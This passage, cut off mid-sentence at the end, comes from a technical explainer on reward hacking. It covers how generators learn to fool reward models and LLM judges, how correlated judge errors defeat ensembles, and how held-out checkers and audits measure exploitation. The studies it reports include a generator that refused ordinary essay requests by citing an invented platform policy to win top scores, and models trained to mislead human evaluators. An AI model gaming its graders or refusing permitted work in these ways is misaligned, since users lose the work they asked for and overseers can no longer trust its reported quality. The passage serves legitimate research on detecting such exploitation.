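The last rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement equal to the variance of the scores times a weight λ. The example below uses invented scores from three verifiers and λ = 0.5.

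| Output | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Fools one verifier | 4.0, 0.2, 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Fools all three | 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 |

The mean ranks the second output above the good answer because one verifier scores it so high. The other two rules rank it below. All three rules rank the output that fools every verifier above the good answer.

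If the verifiers only accept or reject, the minimum rule requires a unanimous vote. This rule also rejects more correct outputs. Three independent verifiers that each accept 90% of correct outputs would unanimously accept only about 73% of them.

Developers can also use disagreement between verifiers to detect exploitation, without including it in the reward. If the generator learns to exploit one verifier, that verifier's scores rise while the others' don't, so the variance between them grows.

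### Early results with reward models

Coste and colleagues repeated the gold-model experiment of Gao and colleagues with ensembles of five verifiers. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and most of their verifiers had 44 million. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, the gold score did not fall when the ensemble used the minimum or the penalty to combine scores, even with reversed labels. When the ensemble used the mean, the gold score fell with reversed labels. The ensembles' final gold scores exceeded the average for single verifiers by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with reversed ones.

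In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the penalty reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented the decline without noticeably lowering performance. A single verifier needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered performance considerably. Four verifiers did better than three, but a fifth added little.

The variance among the verifiers rose when the generator trained on their mean score, nearly tripling with clean labels and growing about 2.5 times with reversed labels. When training penalised disagreement, the variance with reversed labels grew only about 20%. A developer who penalises disagreement therefore loses most of its value as a warning sign, because a flat variance could also mean that the generator has shifted to exploiting errors that all the verifiers share.

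The five verifiers in each ensemble came from the same pretrained model and the same data, and differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether greater differences between verifiers help. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch with different seeds, which changed the initial weights and the sample of training text. They fine-tuned each model five times per task, so they could build ensembles whose members differed in pretraining or only in fine-tuning.

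All 25 reward models for a task were about equally accurate on held-out data of the kind they had trained on. But two models with different pretraining picked a different best output out of 16 more than half the time, both for summaries of Reddit posts and for assistant responses. When the researchers used the largest reward models to select summaries, a bigger evaluator preferred the selected summary to an ordinary one at these rates:

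| Verifier used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Five that differ only in fine-tuning | 87.3% |
| Five that differ in pretraining | 90% |

In reinforcement learning, the evaluator's score sometimes fell while the training objective kept improving. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles whose members differed in pretraining. But the evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. Evaluation with a prompted PaLM 2 judge, which was not trained on that data, showed more exploitation.

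Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean was the best rule or close to it, and that the minimum was generally worse, while Coste and colleagues got better results with the two cautious rules. Label noise may explain part of the difference, because cautious rules protect against an extreme error by one verifier, and such errors are probably more common in small verifiers trained on reversed labels. Cautious rules were also slightly ahead in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments for the smaller reward models on the Reddit summaries.

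Some exploits worked against every ensemble. In the preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant responses were lists. After training against an ensemble whose members differed in pretraining, about half of the generator's responses were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. Summaries rewarded for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, because a summary that claims less contains fewer errors. Training against single members of the ensemble produced similar changes.

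Ensembles measure uncertainty well for outputs that are hard to classify but can underestimate it for outputs far from the training data. For example, all five members of an ensemble may have learned the preference for length that Gao and colleagues describe, and then give similarly high scores to a summary longer than any they trained on.

### Why disagreement cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put this problem in mathematical form. After calibration to a common scale, each judge's score is the answer's true quality plus an error. In the simplest version of their model, the error of judge j is c + uⱼ, where c is the same for all judges and uⱼ is that judge's own. Both vary from answer to answer, independently of each other, and average zero. With J judges, the variance of the error in the mean score, and the expected disagreement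 D, are

$$\text{Var}(\bar e) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(u)}{J} \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\text{Var}(u)$$

D is the variance of the judges' scores for one answer. Adding judges shrinks the part of the error that differs between them but not the part they share, and D does not measure the shared part.

Suppose two panels each have four judges with an error variance of 1. In the first panel, the judges share none of this variance, so the mean score has an error variance of 0.25 and the expected disagreement is 0.75. In the second panel, they share 90% of it, so the mean score has an error variance of 0.925, almost as much as a single judge, and the expected disagreement is only 0.075. A developer who chose the panel with less disagreement would therefore get the less accurate mean score.

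No statistic calculated from the judges' scores alone can separate an answer's quality from an error that all the judges share. If three judges all give an essay 0.9, its quality may be 0.9, or it may be 0.2 and all three judges overrate it by 0.7. Afrin and Shihab prove the general result by taking an arbitrary function that averages zero across answers, adding it to the answers' quality and subtracting it from every judge's error, which leaves every score unchanged. To distinguish quality from shared error, a developer needs an outside measure of quality or some further assumption about the errors.

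A stronger judge is an imperfect outside measure. If a developer calculates each judge's error by subtracting the stronger judge's score, any mistake by the stronger judge looks like an error that the whole panel shares. Two outside measures can remove this distortion if their errors are independent, which is most plausible when they work differently, such as an exact answer check and a judge. The researchers compared two learned judges as outside measures. The judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended slightly to rank answers in opposite orders.

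Afrin and Shihab also derive a guarantee for best-of-n sampling. If the errors have tails no heavier than a bell curve's, the expected amount by which the mean score overstates the quality of the best-scoring of K answers is at most

$$\sqrt{2v\log K}$$

plus any fixed offset in the judges' scores for that prompt. Here v is the variance of the error in the mean score (or an upper bound that serves the same purpose when the errors aren't normally distributed). With 64 answers, the limit is 1.44 for the panel with no shared error, 2.77 for the panel with 90% shared error and 2.88 for a single judge. The expected loss of quality, compared with choosing the best of the 64 answers, is at most twice the limit.

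The guarantee assumes that the errors average zero over the answers being searched. It still holds if the search reacts to earlier scores, as long as the errors still average zero at each step. Reinforcement learning can break this condition by making the generator write more of the answers that the judges overrate. The guarantee does not cover training in which the generator and judges change together.

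The researchers tested several rules for combining five reward models on 120 maths problems, choosing among 32 answers to each. The plain mean selected a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems. The other rules did so for between 7.5% and 10.8%, and none clearly differed from the mean. The generator solved only about 3% of problems per attempt, so the test could have missed a modest benefit. Using five models instead of one improved the selection by 2.8 percentage points on average. The researchers also tried to calculate a guarantee from 80 real pairs of answers, but the resulting limit was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful one would require about 100,000 pairs.

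### How many independent votes a panel contains

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine prompted judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Judges from different companies might be expected to share fewer errors than reward models trained on the same data. Each judge had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and Kohli treated the most common label as correct.

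The average correlation between two judges' errors, φ, was 0.391. The number of independent judges that would be equally informative is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\varphi} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.18$$

As the panel grows, the equivalent number of independent judges approaches 1/φ, so even unlimited similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected under independence.

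The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, while the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. If the judges' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time. Across four sets of items, more sophisticated voting methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of this gap, even when they used the correct labels to weight the judges.

Choosing judges from different companies only slightly reduced the correlation between their errors, which averaged about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 across families. The most closely correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Asking the judges to reason before answering raised the average correlation to 0.456.

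Some of these apparent errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since people disagreed about many items. But the panel was also worth only about two votes on RewardBench, where each pair of responses has a known correct choice. It chose correctly 92.7% of the time, compared with 95.5% for its best member. These experiments used fixed items, so they don't show what happens when a generator is trained to score well with a judge.

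### A generator trained on its own judgements

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a generator to produce answers that a judge would accept, then tested its wrong answers on other judges. The generator, Qwen3-4B, wrote four answers to each of 128 school maths problems, and the same model judged them without an answer key. Zhou paired accepted answers with rejected ones and trained the generator on these pairs using direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable. Switching off the generator's reasoning mode and requiring a short structured answer kept accuracy near 20%.

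A program compared each final answer with the key to measure true correctness. Zhou calls this check a hidden anchor, because the judge had no access to the key and training never used the result. On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, averaged over three runs. Accuracy went from 21% to 20%. The new wrong answers were shorter than the old ones and neatly laid out, but contained arithmetic errors.

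When Zhou instead chose the training pairs using the answer key, the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy barely changed, so training on the judge's verdicts had caused the inflation. Even with these correct labels, accuracy rose by only about 3 percentage points, which suggests the training was unlikely to teach the model much maths whichever labels it used. The flat accuracy in the main experiment is therefore weak evidence that the judge's errors prevented learning.

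Zhou then gave the answers to judges that had played no part in training. The table shows one of the three runs. (The last column adds two figures that Zhou reports: the acceptance rate for wrong answers and its distance from the rate for correct ones.)

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after | Correct answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the generator itself) | 65% | 91% | 97% |
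| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% | 65% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 93% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, unanimous | 44% | 55% | 64% |

After training, a panel of three judges from different model families, which accepted an answer only if all three agreed, still accepted 55% of wrong answers, and 65% on average across the three runs. It accepted correct answers only slightly more often. A check for disagreement would have missed these wrong answers, because all three judges accepted them.

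If the three judges had erred independently, they would all have accepted 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918, or 47%, of the wrong answers. The actual figure was 55%, so correlation between their errors explains only 8 percentage points. The panel failed mainly because each judge accepted most of the wrong answers. Before training, the same calculation gives 24%, compared with an actual 44%, so correlation mattered more then. The main evidence for a shared weakness is that after the generator was trained on one judge's verdicts, every judge in the table accepted a larger share of its wrong answers.

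Using the panel as the reward did not prevent exploitation. In runs that trained the generator on the panel's unanimous verdict, the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted rose from 41% to 73% on 128 test problems. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%. The generator's accuracy did not change. Training a Qwen generator with Llama as the only verifier left a gap of 40 percentage points between pass rate and accuracy.

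Zhou offers a theoretical explanation. Suppose each judge is more likely to accept an answer the more plausible it looks. Then the judges as a group are also more likely to accept it, under any voting rule in which an extra acceptance never turns a pass into a fail. Such rules include averages, majorities and unanimous votes. This assumes that plausibility drives every verdict, so the result could fail if a judge ran a program or looked up a fact.

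Two later papers also report that judges' flaws carry over into training. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) finds the same pattern, in which the pass rate rises but accuracy does not, when the judge is a separate, fixed model. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) reports that when several judges share a doubt, the model trained on their verdicts learns to refuse, and that using a panel of judges as the reward does not prevent this.

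### How much depends on low accuracy

Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose because the gap between pass rate and accuracy depends on how many wrong answers there are. If a is accuracy, the gap is

$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\cdot\text{FPR} - a\cdot\text{FNR} \;\le\; 1-a$$

When the generator's accuracy is 20%, the gap can reach 80 percentage points, and Zhou observed a gap of 74. When the generator could reason before answering, its accuracy was between 76% and 88% and the gap was 9 to 13 points.

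The judge was still unreliable in those runs. In one, at an accuracy of about 84%, it still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but far fewer answers were wrong. More capable generators may also make mistakes that are harder to spot. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the share of wrong answers rejected by a verifier without an answer key fell from 68% to 17% as the generators became stronger.

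Accuracy can also be low on hard tasks even when the model can reason freely. Qwen3-1.7B solved 30% of recent programming problems with unrestricted reasoning. As its own judge, it passed 45% of its wrong programs before any training. A panel that required approval from all three judges passed 16%, compared with 26% for its strictest member alone. The panel helped here, but it would have passed only about 7% if the judges' errors had been independent.

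Exploitation did not always occur, even at low accuracy. When the experiment was repeated with Gemma-3-12B as both generator and judge, accuracy stayed near 24% in all five runs. The pass rate rose by 16 to 21 percentage points in three runs and did not rise in the other two.

### Making the judge answer first

The remedy that worked changed how the judge reaches its verdict. When Zhou told the judge to solve each problem itself and reject the answer if unsure, it still accepted 71.9% of the trained generator's wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own final answer before comparing it with the generator's, and to accept only if the two matched. The judge then accepted only 1.2% of wrong answers, although it could see the generator's answer throughout. This test used 128 problems, so 1.2% is about one wrong answer. In a larger test, the judge solved all 1,319 problems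 without seeing the generator's answers. It then accepted about 1% of the wrong answers and 97% of the correct ones.

The method works because a judge that solves the problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. If the generator's solution gives 3 × 42 as 136, a judge asked whether the solution looks right may miss the error, but one that has already written 126 will find a mismatch. The false-positive rate therefore can't exceed the judge's own error rate on these problems, which was about 7%. Under the earlier instruction, the false-positive rate was 71.9%, about ten times that limit, so Zhou concludes that the generator's answer had influenced the judge's supposedly independent solution.

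Zhou also used the judge's blind solutions as the training reward. In three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, and accuracy stayed roughly level. In the repetition with Gemma, a similar reward kept the false-positive rate near 0.5%. But the judge in that experiment had up to 2,048 tokens to solve a problem, while the ordinary judge had 256 to assess an answer, so extra computation may explain some of the difference.

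Having a judge solve the task before grading answers helps only if the judge is able to solve it. Zhou tested this by having judges choose among 16 programs for each problem. When an 8-billion-parameter judge wrote its own solution first, the gap between its pass rate and the true one fell from 38 to 23 percentage points. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 59 to 64 points.

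The method also needs final answers that a program can compare, which proofs and essays lack. Zhou suggests that a judge could instead commit to a rubric or a set of tests for these tasks, but has not tried this.

Where the method does apply, the judge in effect grades against its own answers, and the generator can still exploit errors in them. In Zhou's experiments, the generator had little opportunity to learn such errors because the judge solved 93% of the problems and training was short.

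## Measuring exploitation with a held-out checker

Zhou could tell that the generator's answers had become more convincing but not more correct because a program compared them with an answer key that training never used. That program is a held-out checker, a source of correctness judgements that never supplies training reward. To test for exploitation, a developer samples outputs at each checkpoint, scores them with both the training verifier and the held-out checker, and tracks the gap between the two scores. If the verifier accepts 50% of outputs at the start and the checker accepts 40%, the verifier may just be more lenient. If they accept 80% and 45% at the end, most of the apparent improvement is false, because the verifier's acceptance rate rose by 30 percentage points while the checker's rose by only 5.

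As in Zhou's experiments, the gap is smaller when fewer outputs are wrong, which can hide exploitation. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct output and 30% of wrong ones, and the generator is right 20% of the time. The gap is 0.8 × 30%, or 24 percentage points. If the generator's accuracy then rises to 60% while the verifier's false-positive rate doubles to 60%, the gap is still 24 points (0.4 × 60%). A developer who tracks only the gap would miss this exploitation, but could detect it by also calculating the share of wrong outputs that the verifier accepts.

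### What makes a checker independent

A held-out checker can reveal only the verifier errors that it doesn't share. Kohli's judges shared many mistakes even when they came from different model families, so a checker should also use different information or a different method, such as running a program.

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a case in which new test questions were not enough to measure progress reliably. In one of 16 training runs, Qwen3-4B was trained on HotpotQA questions, and GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference. Su's team tracked progress by having GPT-4o also grade the model's answers to SimpleQA, a set of factual questions not used in training. At around step 400, judged accuracy on SimpleQA began a sudden jump from about 5% to about 95%. No such jump occurred in the other 15 runs.

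Su then searched each response for the reference answer or its main words. In a fixed sample of 150 responses from the end of training, GPT-4o accepted 31.3%, but only 6.7% contained the reference answer. Su does not explain why 31.3% is so far below the peak on the training curve. Of the responses that GPT-4o accepted, 85% did not contain the reference answer. String matching is crude because it misses paraphrases and counts responses that mention the right answer but give another. For the original model, it accepted slightly more responses than GPT-4o did, 8.0% compared with 5.3%. But errors of that size can't explain a 25-point gap that appeared in one run.

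Grading the same responses five times gave almost identical results, so averaging several verdicts would not have helped. The generator had learned to write headings, bullet points and sections labelled "Key context". When Su asked GPT-4o to reformat the original model's answers in a structured style without changing their content, the share it accepted rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. Formatting may therefore account for nearly half of the increase to 31.3%, though Su does not report checking whether the reformatting corrected any answers.

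The string match used the same reference answers as GPT-4o, but headings do not affect a program that searches for words. Su's team has since switched to a much shorter judge prompt and has seen no further exploitation. But they use the new judge for both training and evaluation, so a new exploit could again raise both scores.

A checker also becomes less independent when developers use it to make decisions. Suppose a developer saves 20 equally good checkpoints, and the checker's estimate of each one's accuracy has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the developer picks the checkpoint with the highest estimate, that estimate will be about 3.7 points too high on average. Testing the chosen checkpoint on fresh questions removes this bias.

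Testing on new questions doesn't remove a checker's systematic bias. If the checker overrates long answers, selecting checkpoints by its score favours those that write long answers, and it will overrate their answers to new questions too. The same happens when developers use the checker's results to rewrite the verifier's instructions or decide which runs to continue. Each of these choices selects for answers the checker scores highly, even though the generator never receives a reward from it. Developers can limit the problem by reserving a second checker for the final measurement.

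### How many outputs to audit

The most trustworthy checker is often an expert or an expensive test, and a developer can afford to apply it to only a few outputs. These trusted checks are audits. If a share q of accepted outputs is wrong, the chance that n random audits find at least one wrong output is

$$1 - (1-q)^n$$

If 2% of accepted outputs are wrong, auditing 149 of them gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error, because 0.98 to the power of 149 is just under 0.05. A developer who audits 149 accepted outputs and finds no errors can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 2% of accepted outputs are wrong. For an error rate q, the number of audits needed for this confidence is roughly 3 divided by q.

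| Share of accepted outputs that are wrong | Audits for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Finding one false positive does not show that training made them more common. A developer would need about 1,100 audits at each of two checkpoints to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false positives from 2% to 4% at the 5% significance level.

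The number of audits needed also depends on which part of the run the developer samples. Suppose false positives appear only in the last tenth of a run, where they make up 20% of accepted outputs. They are then 2% of accepted outputs over the whole run, so the developer needs 149 audits when sampling from the whole run and 14 when sampling only from the last tenth.

The calculation assumes perfect audits. If the auditor misses 30% of wrong outputs, a 95% chance of finding one takes 213 audits instead of 149. If the auditor always misses a certain kind of error, no number of audits will find it. A developer can also use audits to correct the training reward, but those audits are then no longer held out.

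### A panel of frontier models as the checker

For open-ended questions, developers often have to use other learned models as the held-out checker. In a study published by Scale AI in May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO separately on 12,519 medical prompts and 19,806 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric. For each subject, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and one with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. The panel graded responses against the same rubrics, but its verdicts never affected the reward.

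At every 25th training step, the researchers graded the generator's responses to 300 test prompts. They looked at the criteria that the verifier credited at that checkpoint but had not credited at the one before, and calculated what share of them the panel rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}\,J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\,N_{i,k}}$$

Here w is the weight of criterion k in the rubric for prompt i. N is 1 if the verifier newly credits the criterion, J is 1 if all three panel members reject it, and each is 0 otherwise. Suppose the verifier newly credits four criteria worth 5, 3, 2 and 2 points, and all three panel members reject the 3-point criterion and one of the 2-point criteria. The exploitation rate is then 5/12, or 42%.

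Counting only new credits excludes errors the verifier already made at the previous checkpoint. Requiring all three judges to reject a criterion makes the estimate cautious, because a false credit goes uncounted if even one judge makes the same mistake as the verifier.

| Subject | Verifier | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
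| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With GPT-4o-mini, the verifier's reward kept rising, but the panel's reward stopped improving. In medicine, the panel's reward rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B, the two rewards stayed close together. Using larger generators did not reduce exploitation. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run against GPT-4o-mini with 14- and 32-billion-parameter generators, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

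The exploitation rate could also rise because real improvement slows. The generator writes new responses at each checkpoint, so a criterion can lose its credit and regain it. When real improvement slows, fewer new credits are genuine, and the false share can grow even if the number of false credits doesn't. HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, gives better evidence that quality fell. The medical generator trained against GPT-4o-mini scored 0.214 before training, 0.293 at step 200 and 0.277 at step 450, so it lost about 19% of its gain. (The paper reports a 25% loss, which doesn't match its scores.) The one trained against GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316. This check isn't fully independent either, because the responses were graded by GPT-4.1, which comes from the same company as both verifiers.

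The researchers also compared the models' judgments with about 3,200 expert labels in each of medicine and science, using an F1 score averaged over passes and fails. The panel members scored between 79 and 81, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. But GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 in both, so this test is not evidence that the panel was more accurate than the stronger verifier. Some of the 15% to 28% of new credits that the panel rejected in the runs with that verifier may have been correct. The responses in this test came from older models that had not trained against either verifier.

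### What the verifiers got wrong

Across the four runs, the panel unanimously rejected 53,447 credits. For each one, Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain in one sentence why the verifier had gone wrong, and then they grouped the explanations.

In 36% of cases, the response met only part of a criterion. For example, a criterion might require a drug's dose and its daily limit, and the response might give only the dose. The grading instructions explicitly told the verifier to reject such responses. In 35%, the verifier credited something that the response only implied, or accepted a claim without the explanation that the criterion required. In the other 29%, the response was on the right topic or named a related concept but did not make the specific claim.

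GPT-4o-mini produced about seven times as many false credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both verifiers and changed little during training. The generator wrote more responses that almost met the criteria, and apparently did not discover a single trick, as the generators that wrote "Thought process:" had. A developer looking for strange outputs would probably miss this kind of exploitation, because a partly complete medical answer looks normal.

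### A stopping signal that needs no panel

Grading every criterion with three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore also tested a signal based on the generator's own probabilities, which they call the self-internalization gap. They put the rubric in the generator's prompt and had it write ten responses to each of 300 test prompts. They then calculated how probable the generator found those responses with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

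$$\Delta = \text{average of}\ \left[\ell_{\text{without rubric}}(o) - \ell_{\text{with rubric}}(o)\right]$$

Here ℓ(o) is the average log-probability per token of response o. If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is log(0.4/0.5), or about −0.22. The gap is normally negative. As it approaches zero, the generator's writing gets closer to what it would write if it could see the rubric.

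In all four runs, this signal tracked the panel's reward closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The verifier's reward peaked at or near the end of every run. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, that reward therefore provided no basis for stopping earlier, although the self-internalization gap levelled off or reversed midway through training.

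The gap could also close if the responses written with the rubric got worse, so the researchers checked those responses in the two runs with GPT-4o-mini and found that they stayed good. In medicine, the panel scored them 0.75 before training and between 0.79 and 0.83 afterwards. Even the untrained generator did far better with the rubric in its prompt than the trained generator ever did without it.

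The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because any two curves that rise and then level off together will correlate highly. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once. The practical benefit was modest. For the three sizes of generator trained on medical prompts against GPT-4o-mini, stopping at the signal's peak lost at most 0.13% of the panel's best reward, while stopping at the peak of the verifier's reward lost between 0.45% and 1.81%.

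The signal also can't reveal faults in the rubric, since it only measures how closely the generator follows the rubric. With GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, the signal kept improving until the end of training, although the responses had become worse overall according to a different test.

### Judging without the rubric

In that test, Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three frontier models compare responses from before and after training. In medicine, with GPT-OSS-120B as the verifier, judges with the rubric preferred the trained generator on 85.8% of prompts. Judges without the rubric preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. These are the average scores that the judges without the rubric gave, on a scale from 1 to 7:

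| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics probably explain this, because about 90% of their weight rewarded responses for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or other faults. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training and contained more false claims. If so, this was reward hacking through the rubric rather than exploitation of the verifier. The panel found the problem only when it didn't use the rubrics, which suggests that the information a checker is given can matter more than which model it is.

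The result may be exaggerated because the researchers told the judges to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate response. The researchers did not ask people to make the same comparison. They also did not train with rebalanced rubrics, so they have not shown that the imbalance caused the decline.

A better verifier reduced the harm. Overall quality in medicine, as judged by GPT-5.4 without the rubric, fell by 2.26 points after training against GPT-4o-mini and by 0.95 after training against GPT-OSS-120B. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

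### When the generator fools the checker too

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a case in which the held-out test gave the wrong answer. They had a "gold-standard" judge, GPT-OSS-120B, score about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, then used these scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges. Some of the small judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the gold judge. The researchers then trained generators against the small judges and had the gold judge score the generators' responses.

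The generators trained against judges that scored immediately showed the familiar pattern: the training judge's scores rose to nearly 9, while the gold judge's scores rose at first and then fell. Larger judges only delayed the fall. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, however, both scores rose. The gold judge's scores rose slowly until around step 700 to 1,000 and then much faster, so by the held-out test these generators had improved greatly.

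The researchers read more than 100 outputs from one of the generators, a Llama-3.1-8B model, and found that it had stopped doing what users asked. When asked for a 350-word essay on habits for success, it wrote that platform policy forbade it to write text. It then marked the end of its response, added a note praising the refusal, and made up a policy that banned such essays. The gold judge gave this response a 9. Every output the researchers read used the same strategy. The gold judge's instructions already contained rules against manipulation, and stricter rules did not help.

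The gold judge was not an independent checker, because the small judges had learned from its scores and its reasoning. When Liu and colleagues trained reasoning judges on the scores alone, the generators' outputs no longer fooled the gold judge. The small judges may have copied the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so that outputs that exploited one also exploited the other. Agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of responses would not have predicted which generators fooled it. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored responses immediately, using rubrics, agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (89.7 compared with 89.3, where 100 is perfect agreement), but the generators trained against the 14-billion-parameter judge did not fool the gold judge.

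The Llama generator also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in training the judges, so shared training can't be the whole explanation. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of responses, the generator scored 89.6%, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5. Another Llama generator, trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on difficult prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. GPT-4.1 tended to treat requirements this generator had invented as if they came from the user. The researchers' two Qwen generators scored lower on the benchmark, so the result depends partly on the generator.

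In this case, people could see the problem by reading a few outputs. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had earlier tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) could make errors harder for people to find. They trained one generator to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs, using rewards that stood in for human approval. The story rewards came from reward models trained on human judgements. The program rewards came from the two easiest unit tests for each problem, because people who checked programs usually wrote a few simple tests.

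The researchers then paid 35 people to judge answers about the stories within three minutes and 10 students to judge programs within ten minutes. The evaluators accepted more of the generator's outputs after it was trained, although the outputs were hardly more accurate. The table shows how often the evaluators accepted outputs on problems that the generator got wrong both before and after training.

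| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the generator that answered questions about stories invented more convincing evidence. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the generators misled people far less often.

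Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that faults in the set-up caused much of this effect. The reward models never saw the stories, and the generator saw extracts so short that about 87% of the questions could not be answered from them. The generator therefore had little to learn except how to sound convincing. When they supplied the full stories, used a newer model and let it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training with the general reward model. When they kept the shortened stories but made the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall as the reward rose. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators.

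In *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique, Wen's team replies that the set-up is realistic because many companies shorten inputs to save computation, and people with limited time can't check a long article either. The results for the stories therefore apply best to cases where neither the generator nor the verifier has the information it needs. The results for programs are less affected. About a third of the programming prompts were cut short, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such problems explained most of the effect there.

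The programming results also show how training can weaken an audit. If 2% of accepted programs are wrong and evaluators miss 29.6% of those, a developer needs 212 audits for a 95% chance of catching at least one. If evaluators miss 47.9%, the number rises to 286. Both figures assume that evaluators are equally likely to miss each wrong program. Nearly all evaluators could miss a program that fails only on rarely tested inputs.

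## Detecting exploitation from the training run, and what that cannot show

Audits and held-out checkers add work at every checkpoint, but a training run already records the prompts, the outputs, the verifier's scores and the generator's own probabilities. Several teams have built detectors that work mainly from this record, and they report catching most of the exploitation in their tests. However, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that the record cannot in general show whether the outputs accepted by a fixed verifier are wrong, so a developer needs outside information about correctness.

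### Rewording an output and scoring it again

A good answer should keep most of its score when someone changes its layout. An answer that owes its score to headings and bullet points should lose some of it. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, built a detector on this idea. For each output, they make five versions with the same content in a different format, and five that keep the format but paraphrase the text or extract its key information. They then calculate

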